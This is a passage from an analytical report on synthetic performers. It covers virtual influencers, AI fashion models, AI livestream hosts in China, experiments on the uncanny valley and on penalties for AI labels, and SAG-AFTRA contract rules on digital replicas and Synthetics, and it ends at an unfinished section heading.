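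Synthetic presenters have done much better in company training videos, where viewers don't choose the presenter. The British company Synthesia, which sells synthetic presenters that read out a typed script, had more than $100 million in annual revenue by 2025, and about 90 of the 100 largest US companies were using it. Companies would otherwise have hired an actor for a day to make some of those videos, but many would have been slides or a memo. Synthesia's presenters are copies of real actors, and in 2025 the company set aside $1 million in shares for those actors.

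### Market forecasts for virtual influencers

Lil Miquela, the best-known virtual influencer, had about three million Instagram followers by 2022. Lu do Magalu, the animated face of a Brazilian retailer, had more than 25 million across all platforms. WGSN, a company that sells trend forecasts to brands, predicted that the virtual influencer market would reach $22 billion by 2025, according to *What Drives Virtual Influencer's Impact?* (Cascio Rizzo, Berger and Villarroel Ordenes, 2023).

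Spending on virtual influencers in 2025 almost certainly fell short of WGSN's figure. Influencer Marketing Hub, a trade publisher, put spending on all influencers, human and virtual, at about $33 billion that year, so virtual ones would have needed two-thirds of the total. Even Grand View Research, which sells reports on the virtual influencer market and has no incentive to understate its size, estimated $6 billion for 2024, with growth of about 41% a year. That gives roughly $8.5 billion for 2025, well under half of WGSN's figure, and Grand View's estimate comes from a model, not a count of contracts.

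Some other figures also came from companies with something to sell. The Influencer Marketing Factory, an agency that runs influencer campaigns, reported in 2022 that about 75% of Generation Z followed at least one virtual influencer. The agency surveyed Americans, and the United States has roughly 70 million people in that generation, so the claim implies more than 50 million followers. The ten popular virtual influencers that Cascio Rizzo and colleagues list had about ten million Instagram followers in total worldwide, and more than half of those followed Lu do Magalu. The respondents may have been counting cartoon characters such as Barbie.

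The estimate of Lil Miquela's income is also doubtful. In 2020 the online marketplace OnBuy said the character would earn about £8.9 million that year, at roughly £6,550 a sponsored post. Earning that much would take nearly 1,400 sponsored posts, or almost four a day.

Brands' behaviour is a better guide, though it is hard to see from outside. *Influencers are changing holiday marketing* (Karlovitch, 2026) reported that Unilever went from working with 20,000 influencers to 500,000 in two years. This growth gives no sign that brands are abandoning influencers for a few famous virtual characters, but the headcount doesn't show what each influencer earns or how many are AI-generated. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* reported on a Guardian investigation that found brands promoting products with AI-generated influencers. These are much cheaper to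 make than Lil Miquela was, and a forecast based on famous characters would miss them. Consumers were less enthusiastic in a German survey, where one in three women said they hate virtual influencers, according to Graf's *Jede dritte Frau hasst virtuelle Influencer*.

### What the field studies measured

Cascio Rizzo and colleagues studied 9,766 Instagram posts by 28 virtual influencers, published between 2014 and 2022 and supplied by a marketing agency. They used face-detection software to find posts in which the character appeared with someone else. These posts got 70% more likes and comments than the others. After they controlled for factors such as the number of posts, the subject and the time of day, the difference fell to 27%, or about 3,300 likes and comments per post. It fell to 13% when they compared only posts that were otherwise similar, so the true effect is probably smaller than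 the 27% that people usually quote.

The researchers think that appearing with a companion makes the character look more human and therefore more trustworthy. To test this, they matched the posts with posts by human influencers. Companions raised engagement by 14% for the virtual influencers but by only 3% for the humans, and the 3% could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, 140 people saw a virtual influencer recommend a bar, either alone or with a companion. The companion raised people's stated willingness to like or comment from 1.6 to 2.3 on a seven-point scale, so most people were still unlikely to respond.

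The study does not show that virtual influencers outperform human ones, and it cannot show whether they take work from them, because engagement data don't reveal whether a brand would otherwise have hired a human influencer, paid for a billboard or done nothing. Engagement can even rise along with human work. Posts with a real person as the companion got 28% more engagement, compared with 16% more for a virtual companion, so a brand that followed the study's advice might hire a model to appear with the character.

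For *Real Talk, Virtual Faces* (2026), Chaudhry, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan collected 69,498 English comments from the YouTube channels of three virtual acts (Lil Miquela, the cartoon K-pop singer APOKI and the AI-generated model Milla Sofia) and three human acts with similar content and subscriber numbers. They used software to classify each comment by mood and topic.

| Share of comments | Virtual | Human |
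|---|---|---|
| Positive | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| Negative | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| About being artificial | 18.4% | 0.5% |
| About appearance | 17.0% | 15.9% |

Two-thirds of the comments on the virtual acts were positive. Fewer than one in five mentioned that the performer was artificial, and about a quarter of those were negative. Without the comments that mention artificiality, the negative share for the virtual acts falls from 12.5% to about 10%, so roughly half of the gap with the human acts comes from those comments. The gap was widest on mental health, where 81% of comments on the virtual channels were negative, against 42% on the human ones.

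The study compares only three pairs, and one matches a solo cartoon singer with a human girl group, so differences between the acts could explain much of the result. The comments also come from people who had already chosen to watch, so the data exclude anyone who dislikes virtual influencers enough to avoid them, and anyone who stopped watching a human channel for a virtual one. Laboratory experiments on trust and disclosure can deal with the first problem.

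### FN Meka and the promise of control

Brands like virtual influencers partly because they can control them. Cascio Rizzo and colleagues note that Tiger Woods's private troubles cost the companies he endorsed about 2% of their market value. In 2000 John Casablancas, who ran the model agency Elite, made the same argument for its virtual model, Webbie Tookay, who did not become a supermodel. He said she would never gain weight or find "some idiot boyfriend" (Gebler Davies, 2000, *Cyberbabes kick ass into our lives*).

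FN Meka was a computer-generated rapper with about ten million followers on TikTok. Anthony Martini, one of its creators, argued in 2021 that scouting for talent was inefficient and that companies could now build artists out of elements proven to work. Capitol Records signed the character in August 2022, then dropped it within two weeks and apologised. The activist group Industry Blackout had called it a caricature of Black people, pointing to racial slurs in the lyrics and a picture of a police officer beating the character in prison.

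FN Meka had no human frontman who could misbehave, but people wrote its material, and the public held the label responsible for it. The character was popular until people outside its audience looked at it closely. It also relied on a human performer, at least at first. The rapper Kyle the Hooligan said he had performed as FN Meka and had never been paid. The character's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether audiences would accept a rapper with no human performer.

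Meta's experiment is a better test of demand. In September 2023 the company launched 28 AI characters with their own social media profiles, several using the faces of celebrities such as Kendall Jenner. It shut them down in less than a year.

### AI fashion models

An endorsement is worth money because it comes from a particular person, who has supposedly tried the product and has a reputation to lose. A virtual influencer has not tried the product and has no reputation to lose. In a catalogue picture, the person only shows how a coat hangs, so any suitable body will do. Reading a script aloud is closer to catalogue modelling than to endorsement, which is why Han is learning to interview. Most jobs mix the two kinds of work, but how much a job depends on a particular person predicts fairly well where synthetic performers have spread.

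Clothing retailers quickly adopted AI-generated images. The German online retailer Zalando told Reuters in May 2025 that about 70% of its editorial campaign images in the last quarter of 2024 were AI-generated, and that the method cut costs by 90%. That summer, readers complained about a Guess advertisement in American *Vogue* that featured an AI-generated woman. H&M announced digital replicas of 30 real models in March 2025 and said the models would own the rights to them. By the end of 2025, Zara was using AI to put new clothes on existing photographs of models, with their consent. One of the models said the fee was the same as for a new shoot, but makeup artists, photographers and assistants had no such arrangement.

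There seems to be no published count of models' bookings before and after retailers adopted generated images. Zalando's 70% is a share of pictures, which doesn't measure lost work if the total number of pictures has changed. Suppose a retailer used to shoot 1,000 pictures a quarter. If it still publishes 1,000 and generates 70% of them, it shoots 300, and models lose 70% of the work. If cheap images lead it to publish 3,000 and it generates the same share, it still shoots 900, and models lose 10%. Smaller sellers who used to photograph clothes on a hanger take no work from human models when they add a generated one.

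The loss probably falls hardest on models who work for catalogues and online shops, because brands hire famous models partly for their names. Elite's forecast in 2000 got this backwards by starting with a supermodel.

### AI livestream sellers in China

Livestream selling, in which a host demonstrates products on video and viewers buy as they watch, comes closest to direct competition between people and their copies. By 2023 Chinese companies were selling digital replicas of hosts, made from a minute of video, for about 8,000 yuan ($1,100). Many shops kept people for the busy hours and used replicas late at night, when no host was working, so this use displaced little human work.

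In June 2025 the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao and a co-host appeared as digital replicas in a livestream on Baidu's shopping platform. It ran for more than six hours and took in 55 million yuan ($7.7 million), more than Luo's in-person stream there the month before, which lasted about four hours. The sales figure came from Baidu, which supplied the technology. Viewers also came because of Luo's name, so the result is stronger evidence about copying a celebrity than about replacing one.

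The best available evidence on ordinary hosts is their pay. *MIT Technology Review*, citing the research company iiMedia, reported in 2023 that the average salary of Chinese livestream hosts had fallen 20% in a year. AI replicas may have contributed, but millions of people had also taken up the work, which would lower pay even without replicas. Separating the two effects would require comparing hosts' pay in shops that adopted replicas with hosts' pay in similar shops that did not.

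## Experiments on how audiences respond to artificial performers

It is rarely clear from ticket sales and streaming figures why audiences responded as they did, because each release has its own story, price and publicity. In experiments, psychologists can change one thing at a time. They have tested whether nearly human figures put people off, whether people can tell AI faces, voices and songs from human ones, and whether people think less of the same work when they believe AI made it.

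### Mori's curve

One explanation for the failure of *The Spirits Within* was that nearly human faces made audiences uneasy. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori described this effect in a 1970 essay, published in an authorised translation as *The Uncanny Valley* (2012). The English term "uncanny valley" first appeared in a 1978 book about robots, according to *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012).

Mori imagined a graph with human likeness along the bottom and "affinity", roughly warmth or kinship, up the side. An industrial robot sits near the origin because it hardly looks human and nobody feels much for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is halfway up a first hill. Further along, the curve plunges below zero into a valley, and Mori placed a realistic prosthetic hand near the bottom. The curve then climbs to its highest point, a healthy human being. Mori thought movement would make the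 hills higher and the valley deeper. He wrote that a robot at the 1970 world's fair in Osaka could smile, but that the smile turned creepy at half speed.

The curve was a conjecture from experience, not measurements. Mori advised designers to aim for the first hill, which is roughly where cartoon-like performers such as Hatsune Miku fall. He also thought that context mattered. Japanese bunraku puppets are less realistic than a good prosthetic hand, yet theatre audiences warm to them because they sit at a distance and become absorbed in the play. The effect of the prosthetic hand depends as much on what a person knows as on how it looks, because it becomes eerie when they realise it is artificial, for instance on feeling its cold, limp grip.

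According to Mori's curve, audiences may like a figure less as it becomes more humanlike. This would have been a useful warning to Steve Glenn, who predicted in the early 1990s that believable virtual actors would arrive within a decade, and to Mike Boudry, who predicted in 1997 that they would arrive within five years. The curve could not have corrected their dates, because it plots liking against human likeness, not time. It also rises again after the valley, so it does not support the view that the valley is a permanent barrier.

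### What later tests found

A proper test of the uncanny valley needs at least three kinds of figure: clearly artificial, almost human and fully human. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) pooled 72 studies, half of which had fewer than 65 participants. It measured the effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual ratings). If people on average rate a human face 5 and a nearly human face 4, and the standard deviation is one point, *g* is 1.

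The table's last column converts each *g* into the chance that a randomly chosen rating of the nearly human figure is worse than a randomly chosen rating of the comparison figure. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. The formula is $\Phi(g/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Comparison | *g* | Chance that the nearly human figure does worse |
|---|---|---|
| All effects | 1.01 | 76% |
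| All effects, without the noisiest 27% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Nearly human against fully human | 1.34 | 83% |
| Nearly human against clearly artificial | 0.64 | 67% |

The comparison with fully human figures is weak evidence for an uncanny valley, because the same gap would appear if people liked figures more the more human they looked. Only the comparison with clearly artificial figures tests whether liking drops as figures become nearly human, and that effect is about half as large. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, a common sign that journals published striking results and left out dull ones, so the researchers repeated the calculation without the noisiest results and still found an effect. The effect varied enormously from study to study, so 0.64 is an average over very different situations.

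A second meta-analysis, *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022), reached a more cautious conclusion. It pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants who had rated robots on a standard questionnaire. Any study that used the questionnaire was included, whereas Diel and colleagues had searched for papers that mentioned the uncanny valley. People liked robots more as they became moderately human-like. Very few of the robots were close to human, so the data could neither confirm nor refute the predicted drop in liking at that point. Moving robots seemed more human than still ones but not necessarily more likable, which gives Mori's claim about movement little support.

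Eeriness and liking are also separate reactions. Diel and colleagues point out that viewers may feel warmly toward the conductor in *The Polar Express* and still find his animation uncanny. Reviewers who complained about the film's lifeless eyes may have been right, but it would have been wrong to predict that the film would fail for that reason.

### Why some faces are unsettling

Psychologists have proposed many explanations for the uncanny valley. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, found no consistent support for the claim that any nearly human figure is unsettling. They found good support for the narrower perceptual mismatch hypothesis, which attributes the unease to features that do not belong together, such as realistic skin around enlarged eyes.

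Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, tested nine kinds of explanation on the same 136 people. Participants rated pictures of faces, cats, houses and invented objects for eeriness and coldness. Some pictures used the Thatcher illusion, which turns the eyes and mouth upside down in an upright face. The most successful explanation, configural processing, predicted eight of the nine significant effects. It holds that people read a face as an arrangement and react badly when the arrangement is slightly off. A version of the idea that people dislike unusual examples of a familiar kind also predicted eight. Perceptual mismatch predicted six, and uncertainty over category, such as whether a figure is a person or a machine, predicted only three. The researchers acknowledge that the scores depend partly on which pictures and predictions they chose. The study also used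 only still pictures, so it couldn't test reactions to movement or speech.

Aversion probably still comes partly from uncertainty about what a figure is. In *Understanding the Uncanny*, 72 people looked at pictures of 60 robots and humans, and both odd features and difficulty telling what the figure was provoked aversion.

Diel and MacDorman also cite a finding that an error of the same size looks eerier in a more realistic face. Better skin can therefore make a character eerier if the eyes and mouth have not improved with it. Releases in the early 2000s could thus improve technically without becoming any easier to watch. But if particular errors cause the unease, it should fade as they are corrected. George Lucas's 2001 remark that computer-generated human characters did not work was fair at the time but a poor guide to the following decades.

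### Whether current AI still triggers the effect

The errors have largely disappeared from still portraits. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), people can no longer tell AI-generated portraits from photographs, and they rate the generated faces as more trustworthy, the opposite of what the uncanny valley hypothesis predicts. In 2022, the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid asked 315 people to sort generated faces from real ones, and the participants were right 48% of the time, slightly below chance.

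The same review describes an experiment by Miller and colleagues in which people judged white AI faces to be human more often than real white faces. The participants who made the most mistakes were also the most confident. This effect comes from training data with too many white faces, so it doesn't extend to every synthetic performer.

Video is further behind. The Markup's *How we tested AI generated dance videos* (2026) describes a test of four commercial models, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1. About a third of the clips had a dancer whose appearance changed from frame to frame, along with abnormal limbs or movements. According to the surviving explanations, such mismatches should unsettle viewers, but the testers counted errors and did not measure viewers' unease. The problems were significantly rarer and milder than in late 2024. Dance is an unusually hard test because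 the whole body moves quickly.

A head talking to the camera is much easier to generate than a dancer. In an experiment with short science videos, realistic AI presenters earned more trust than cartoon-like ones, and the researchers found no sign that realism caused discomfort, according to Neuroscience News' *Realistic AI Avatars Boost Trust in Science Communication*. Discomfort now depends on the kind of shot, so a generated newsreader probably won't cause it, though a generated ballet may.

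Listeners now often fail to recognise AI-generated voices and songs too. In a 2025 experiment by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and recognised it as AI only about 60% of the time. In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, published by Deezer in November 2025, only 3% correctly classified all three songs they heard, two of which were fully AI-generated. About 12.5% would have got all three right by guessing at random ($0.5^3$), so misleading cues probably influenced many listeners.

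Listeners' mistakes about which music is AI-made also harm human performers. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports that about 80% of participants thought the calm human piece was by AI, and 77% thought the calm AI piece was by a human.

These results count against Richard Masur's doubt in 1998 that a computer could reproduce an actress's particular mixture of qualities, at least for a face or voice. They support Coerte Voorhees's forecast that viewers won't be able to tell that Val Kilmer's performance is generated, but only for viewers who have not heard about it. They are weak evidence about long acted scenes, because participants mostly judged single pictures, short clips or songs.

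### The same work with a different label

If people cannot tell AI-made work from human work, their beliefs about its origin may matter more than how it looks or sounds. Label experiments test this by showing everyone the same work and telling some of them that AI made it.

In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) randomly assigned 178 people to three groups. Everyone heard 18 excerpts from a set of 76 AI-generated instrumental pieces. The researchers told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. They told the third group that it would hear both human and AI music and should guess which was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, average liking was 3.18 in the group told the music came from soundtracks, 2.88 in the group told it was by AI and 2.87 in the guessing group.

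Suspecting that the music was AI-made therefore seems to have lowered ratings as much as being certain of it. But no group heard the pieces without any hint, so the word "soundtrack" may instead have raised the score and the AI label may have had no effect. When the researchers allowed for differences between listeners, including their attitude to AI, the gap shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that attitudes drove most of the effect. Plausible values for the adjusted gap ranged from slightly below zero to 0.43, so the experiment was too small to rule out a real penalty. Listeners rated Suno's pieces 0.59 points higher than those of a rival music generator, Stable Audio, which is about twice the effect of the label.

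Labels had a larger effect when listeners had to choose. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions*, people compared an AI piece with a human one. Some were given the correct labels and others were given them swapped. For calm music, 41% preferred the AI piece when it was correctly labeled and 72% when it was labeled as human. Of the 34 people who preferred the calm AI piece, 32 believed that a person had composed it. The odds of preferring AI music were about three times as high with the swapped labels, but the plausible range was wide, from 1.2 to 7.4 times.

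Both experiments concern composers, and the results may not apply to performers. Stammer and colleagues describe the closest test, in which Ansani and others played people identical piano performances. Listeners gave higher ratings when they believed the pianist was human. Genre can also matter. In another set of experiments that Stammer and colleagues cite, an AI label lowered people's liking of classical music but not of electronic music, which already sounded artificial.

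There seems to be no published experiment testing whether viewers respond differently to a full acted scene when told it is AI-generated. The closest evidence comes from a study of facial expressions, in which Eiserbeck and colleagues showed 30 people real photographs and described some as authentic and others as AI-generated. Smiles seemed less positive when people thought they were AI-generated, while angry faces had the same effect either way. If that carries over to film, knowing that a character is AI-generated would weaken audiences' response to a villain less than to a likable character, but a study of 30 people looking at photographs is too little evidence to rely on.

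There is more evidence on pictures and text, and it mostly agrees. *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, a meta-analysis by De Rooij, covers 191 effect sizes from experiments published between 2017 and 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*. An AI label had a small negative effect on how people perceived a picture and on the emotion they felt, and a moderate negative effect on the meaning they found in it. The size of the bias varied with age, which De Rooij reads as a possible generational shift. For creative writing, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports a consistent penalty for disclosing AI use across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, even when AI had only helped a human author. A film in which a person performs and AI supplies the image might therefore face some of the penalty too.

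### Ratings and payment

A low rating harms an artist only if it changes what people buy or watch. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 Americans and a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown. Half the participants believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew it came from ChatGPT. The researchers stopped the story before the ending and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each person would give up to read the rest, and how many minutes of dull typing they would do for it.

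A random draw then set the price. People whose offer was at least as high as the price got the ending and paid the price drawn, not their own offer, so they had no reason to understate or exaggerate. (Offering less than the ending was worth to them could only lose them a bargain.)

Participants who knew that the story was AI-generated rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest differences in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But on average they offered only 0.2 cents (about 1%) less money and less than 2% less typing time, and they spent about as long reading. More than a third of all participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the AI label made almost no difference even to these people's offers.

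Participants had already read half the story, so the experiment does not measure how many people would refuse to start. The sums were also tiny, so a participant might give up 18 cents to find out how an AI story ends and still not buy a cinema ticket for an AI film. Abel and Johnson could rule out an effect on payment larger than 0.18 standard deviations, but not a smaller one.

Many people dislike the idea of artificial performers, but this dislike predicts their behaviour poorly. The results therefore weigh against SAG-AFTRA's remark in 2025 that audiences were not interested in computer-generated work, and against Hill's forecast that Tilly Norwood will fail because nobody wants to watch an automaton. The results do not show that Norwood will succeed, because a film can fail for other reasons even if the label reduces interest only slightly.

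### Attachment to performers who do not exist

The union's deeper objection was that Norwood had no life experience to draw on. One version of this claim is that audiences cannot bond with someone who does not exist. Psychologists call a one-sided bond with a media figure parasocial, a term Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced in 1956 to describe viewers' feeling that they knew television hosts.

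Viewers form bonds with fictional characters. Keren Eyal and Jonathan Cohen surveyed 279 students after the last episode of the sitcom *Friends* in 2004, and found that those with stronger bonds to their favourite character were more distressed at losing them. Because real actors played the characters, the study's results don't distinguish attachment to the character from attachment to the performer.

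In 2011 Alexis Lauricella, Alice Gola and Sandra Calvert showed 21-month-olds a video in which a puppet stacked cups by size. The children learned more from Elmo, whom they knew from *Sesame Street*, than from a Taiwanese character that was new to them. In a follow-up study, children who had spent three months with toys and videos of the Taiwanese character learned better from it. Those who had hugged, fed or otherwise cared for the toy most tended to learn the most. Over time, the children had formed a bond with a character that was plainly not human, and the bond helped them learn.

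Adults respond similarly to virtual influencers. Jan-Philipp Stein, Priska Breves and Nora Anders showed 179 people either a human or a virtual influencer and found no significant difference in how strong their parasocial responses were, although participants saw the virtual influencer as less human and less like themselves. Chaudhry and colleagues cite other studies that found parasocial bonds with virtual influencers, and one that found polarised comments on Lil Miquela's Instagram posts.

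*A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (Chu, Looi and Liu, 2026) pooled 46 experiments. People had less favourable attitudes towards virtual influencers and their messages than towards human ones, but were just as likely to intend to act on the message, or to act on it. Virtual influencers did worse when they had few followers or when the experimenters did not reveal the number, but almost as well as human ones when the number was high. Realistic virtual influencers were somewhat more persuasive than anime-like ones, which counts against Mori's advice to aim for only moderate human likeness, at least in advertising.

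Part of the apparent resistance to artificial performers may therefore be indifference to unknown ones. That fits the case of Aki Ross, who was unknown to audiences. It also counts against Bob Fisher's 1997 view that a successful Kyoko Date would need a live artist to represent her. It does not support HoriPro's forecast for Date, because the virtual performers in the experiments start with a large following, and the results do not show how to win one.

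Most of the popular characters still have people behind them. Elmo has a puppeteer, and the characters of *Ne Zha 2*, a Chinese animated film that took more than $2 billion in 2025, have voice actors and animators. There is less evidence about characters without human performers. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, abruptly removed its erotic role-play, and the psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users reacted as if they had lost someone. No human had performed the part, but a chatbot replies to its users, so their bond with it is less one-sided than a film fan's bond with a character.

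Audiences can become attached to performers who do not exist, but there is good evidence that some people care whether there is a person behind the work. When Stammer and colleagues asked listeners for their thoughts on AI music, many mentioned the human touch, an artist's personality or the history behind a song. Others did not mind where the music came from as long as it sounded good.

### Why laboratory and market results differ

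Laboratory results can be too pessimistic about synthetic performers or too optimistic. They are too optimistic about recorded music. A penalty of 0.28 standard deviations, the size that Abel and Johnson found for stories, would turn an even choice between two equally good songs into one of about 42 to 58. Suppose new songs compete on those terms and a third of them are generated, as on Apple Music. Generated songs should then get about 27% of the listening to new music:

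$$\frac{(1/3) \times 42}{(1/3) \times 42 + (2/3) \times 58} \approx 0.27$$

By the rough estimate for Deezer, generated tracks actually get about 2% of listening to new music. The comparison is crude because most new songs by people also go unheard, but the gap is far too large to be explained by dislike of an AI label, especially as most generated tracks had no label. Experimenters choose the songs and pay people to hear them, whereas in the market a song first has to reach listeners, and human artists have fans, concerts and publicity to help.

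For low-budget serials, the experiments instead underestimate the audience, partly because of how they were conducted. An experiment that measured people's opinion of AI drama would hardly have led anyone to expect 200 billion views in a month on Douyin.

Exposure in these experiments is usually brief. *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* is an extreme case. Such experiments capture a first reaction, but viewers of a serial have dozens of episodes to get used to its characters. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, people met the same robots several times and found them less eerie with repetition.

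Many experiments also ask for opinions instead of observing behaviour, and opinions about AI partly express people's values. The German survey in which one in three women said they hated virtual influencers is probably good evidence of how those women feel, but weak evidence of whether they will scroll past a virtual influencer's posts.

The experiments also depend on participants noticing the label. Before participants rated the music, Stammer and colleagues asked them who had composed it, to check that they had paid attention. In an app, the label is a few small words that a viewer can ignore. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that the penalty for work labelled as AI weakened substantially when participants did not have to compare it directly with human work. Participants also rated human work as more creative when they had seen it beside pictures labelled as AI. If the streaming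 services' new labels are prominent enough, they could benefit human musicians more than experiments with a single labelled work suggest.

These experiments would not have corrected the forecasts about jobs, because they do not measure what a producer saves. Tom Hanks worried in 2001 that studios would choose cheaper electronic characters. In an invented example, a serial with actors costs $60,000 and earns $100,000, while a generated version costs $10,000 and earns $84,000 because the label drives away 16% of the audience. The generated version raises the profit from $40,000 to $74,000, so the producer has a reason not to hire actors even though the audience prefers them.

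## Union contracts and laws on synthetic performers

A producer who can make a serial for $10,000 instead of $60,000 has a good reason to drop the actors, unless a contract or a law prevents it. Most early forecasters compared the cost of a computer with the cost of a star and assumed that producers could choose whichever was cheaper. Since 2023, SAG-AFTRA's contracts have restricted how large American producers use digital replicas and invented performers.

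### From the 1990s to the 2023 strike

The actors' union, then called the Screen Actors Guild, was worried about digital actors in the late 1990s. It joined Fred Astaire's widow in lobbying California to restrict digital copies of dead stars, and in 1999 the state extended heirs' control over a celebrity's likeness from 50 years after death to 70. Living actors mostly had to negotiate for themselves. In 2002, Alvy Ray Smith advised them to find out who would own their digital likeness, and his advice stayed relevant for two decades.

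After a 118-day strike in 2023, SAG-AFTRA won a film and television contract that requires producers to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica and to pay for its use. If a producer generates a principal actor's scenes instead of filming them, it must pay the actor for the days it judges the actor would otherwise have worked, so it saves only on other filming costs.

SAG-AFTRA (2023) called the contract's AI terms the "first-ever crucial protections" and reported that members had approved the contract by 78.33% on a turnout of 38.15%. The terms on invented performers were weaker. A producer who wanted to use a Synthetic had to notify the union and bargain, but the contract set no price and no test for the producer to pass.

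### Commercials and video games

In 2025 SAG-AFTRA agreed a three-year contract for commercials with the body that bargains for large advertisers and their agencies. An advertiser that generates a performance with an actor's replica must now get informed consent and pay 1.5 times the session fee, plus the usual fees for holding and showing the advertisement. Advertisers also need consent to train AI on performers' data. SAG-AFTRA (2025) said the contract would "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers". Members approved it with 96.90% of the vote.

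As a hypothetical example of the higher fee's effect, suppose an actor's session fee is $1,000, the crew, studio and travel for a shoot cost $20,000, and generating the same scene costs $2,000. Filming the actor costs the advertiser $21,000. Using the replica costs $3,500, including $1,500 for the actor. The actor earns more for that advertisement and the advertiser saves $17,500, but the crew loses the job. In a simple on-screen job where the session fee is most of the cost, the higher fee could make the replica more expensive than filming the actor.

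Steve Glenn predicted in the early 1990s that advertisers would need to film actors less. His prediction could come true under this contract without advertisers paying actors less.

Video game performers struck from 2024 to 2025 over generative AI. More than nine months into the strike, SAG-AFTRA had signed over 195 games to its interim and low-budget agreements, which shows that many developers were willing to accept its AI terms even though the large companies were not. The settlement that performers approved in July 2025 requires consent and disclosure for replicas, and it lets performers suspend their consent to new generated material during a strike. Otherwise, a company could keep using replicas to produce new material while the actors were on strike.

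In November 2026 the union introduced an agreement that lets developers who don't yet have funding hire its members for demos, according to VGC's *Union actors could appear in early game demos, under new SAG-AFTRA plan* (2026). The agreement excludes crowdfunded games. The union presented it as help for developers seeking money, but it also gives them an alternative to a generated voice when they can least afford an actor.

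### The 2026 film and television agreement

The current film and television contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Members approved it with 91.42% of the vote on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Only about 18% of eligible members therefore voted for it, compared with about 30% in 2023. The low turnout could mean that members were content or that they had lost interest.

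The contract's rules on invented performers apply only to a Synthetic, which the producer must have made with generative AI. A character with a human voice still doesn't count as a Synthetic, so a producer can avoid these rules by generating the character's face and body and hiring an actor for a few days of voice recording instead of several weeks on set.

Under the main new rule for figures that meet the definition, producers state that they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They have to show that value compared with both a live performance and what a digital replica could do.

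The comparison with a replica rules out danger as a justification for using a Synthetic, which would be the most obvious excuse. If a producer wants to generate a woman falling from a burning tower because the fall would kill a stunt performer, the union can answer that the producer could generate it with a replica of a stunt performer, since replicas and Synthetics can do nearly the same things. The stunt performer can then refuse or be paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, mentioned another possible justification to TheWrap: a character that is itself synthetic. The heroine of Tilly Norwood's planned film would fit that description.

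The two sides did not define "significant additional value", and they will probably disagree most about whether saving money counts. The value has to go to the film, which suggests that a lower wage bill is not enough. A producer could reply that the money saved by not hiring forty actors as courtiers paid for a better battle scene. If the union and the producer cannot agree, an arbitrator decides. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, a delay that costs money if the producer has already booked a sound stage.

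If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages, and the arbitrator may award more than a human actor would have earned in the role. This matters because producers will sometimes get away with it. Let $W$ be the actor's pay, $c$ the cost of generating the role, $p$ the chance that the union finds out and wins, and $D$ the damages. Breaking the rule loses money on average only if

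$$pD > W - c$$

Suppose the role would have paid $50,000, the generated version costs $5,000, and the union wins half the time. Damages equal to the actor's pay would cost the producer $25,000 on average, which is less than the $45,000 saved, so breaking the contract would still be profitable. Damages would have to exceed $90,000 to deter it. An arbitrator may award that much but does not have to.

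Many people had expected the union to ask for a simpler remedy, the "Tilly Tax", under which a producer using a Synthetic would pay a union fund what a member would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was unacceptable because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The tax would have given the union a guaranteed payment each time a producer used a Synthetic, but it would also have let any studio that paid it use as many Synthetics as it liked. Crabtree-Ireland argues that uncertainty about how an arbitrator will rule is itself a deterrent. It could plausibly deter a cautious studio's lawyers, though a few awards in the producers' favour would quickly weaken the effect.

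The union also tightened the rules on replicas, as the Association of Talent Agents summarised them:

- A producer who uses a replica that somebody else made, such as one the actor already owns, must pay at least the day rate and the residuals (payments for reuse) that a live performance would earn. Previously the two sides could agree any price.
- From July 2027, producers need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. The 2023 contract let them do it without asking.
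- Producers may alter a performance without fresh consent only within the script that the actor had received by the last day of filming the scene, so they cannot rewrite the script afterwards and call the change "scripted".
- During a strike, producers may not use a replica where the actor could have refused both the work and the use.
- Producers must have a business reason for asking to scan someone, but they do not have to volunteer it.

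The dubbing rule may affect more work than the rule on Synthetics, at least at first, because studios already release most large films in many languages. It protects the original actor's control over the performance but does not directly protect the dubbing actors abroad, who lose the job if the original actor agrees.

A producer that sells an outside company the right to train a public, commercial AI system on its films must now notify the union and, if asked, discuss payment. This clause does not require the same of a studio that trains a private model on its own films.

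### What "do not intend" commits producers to

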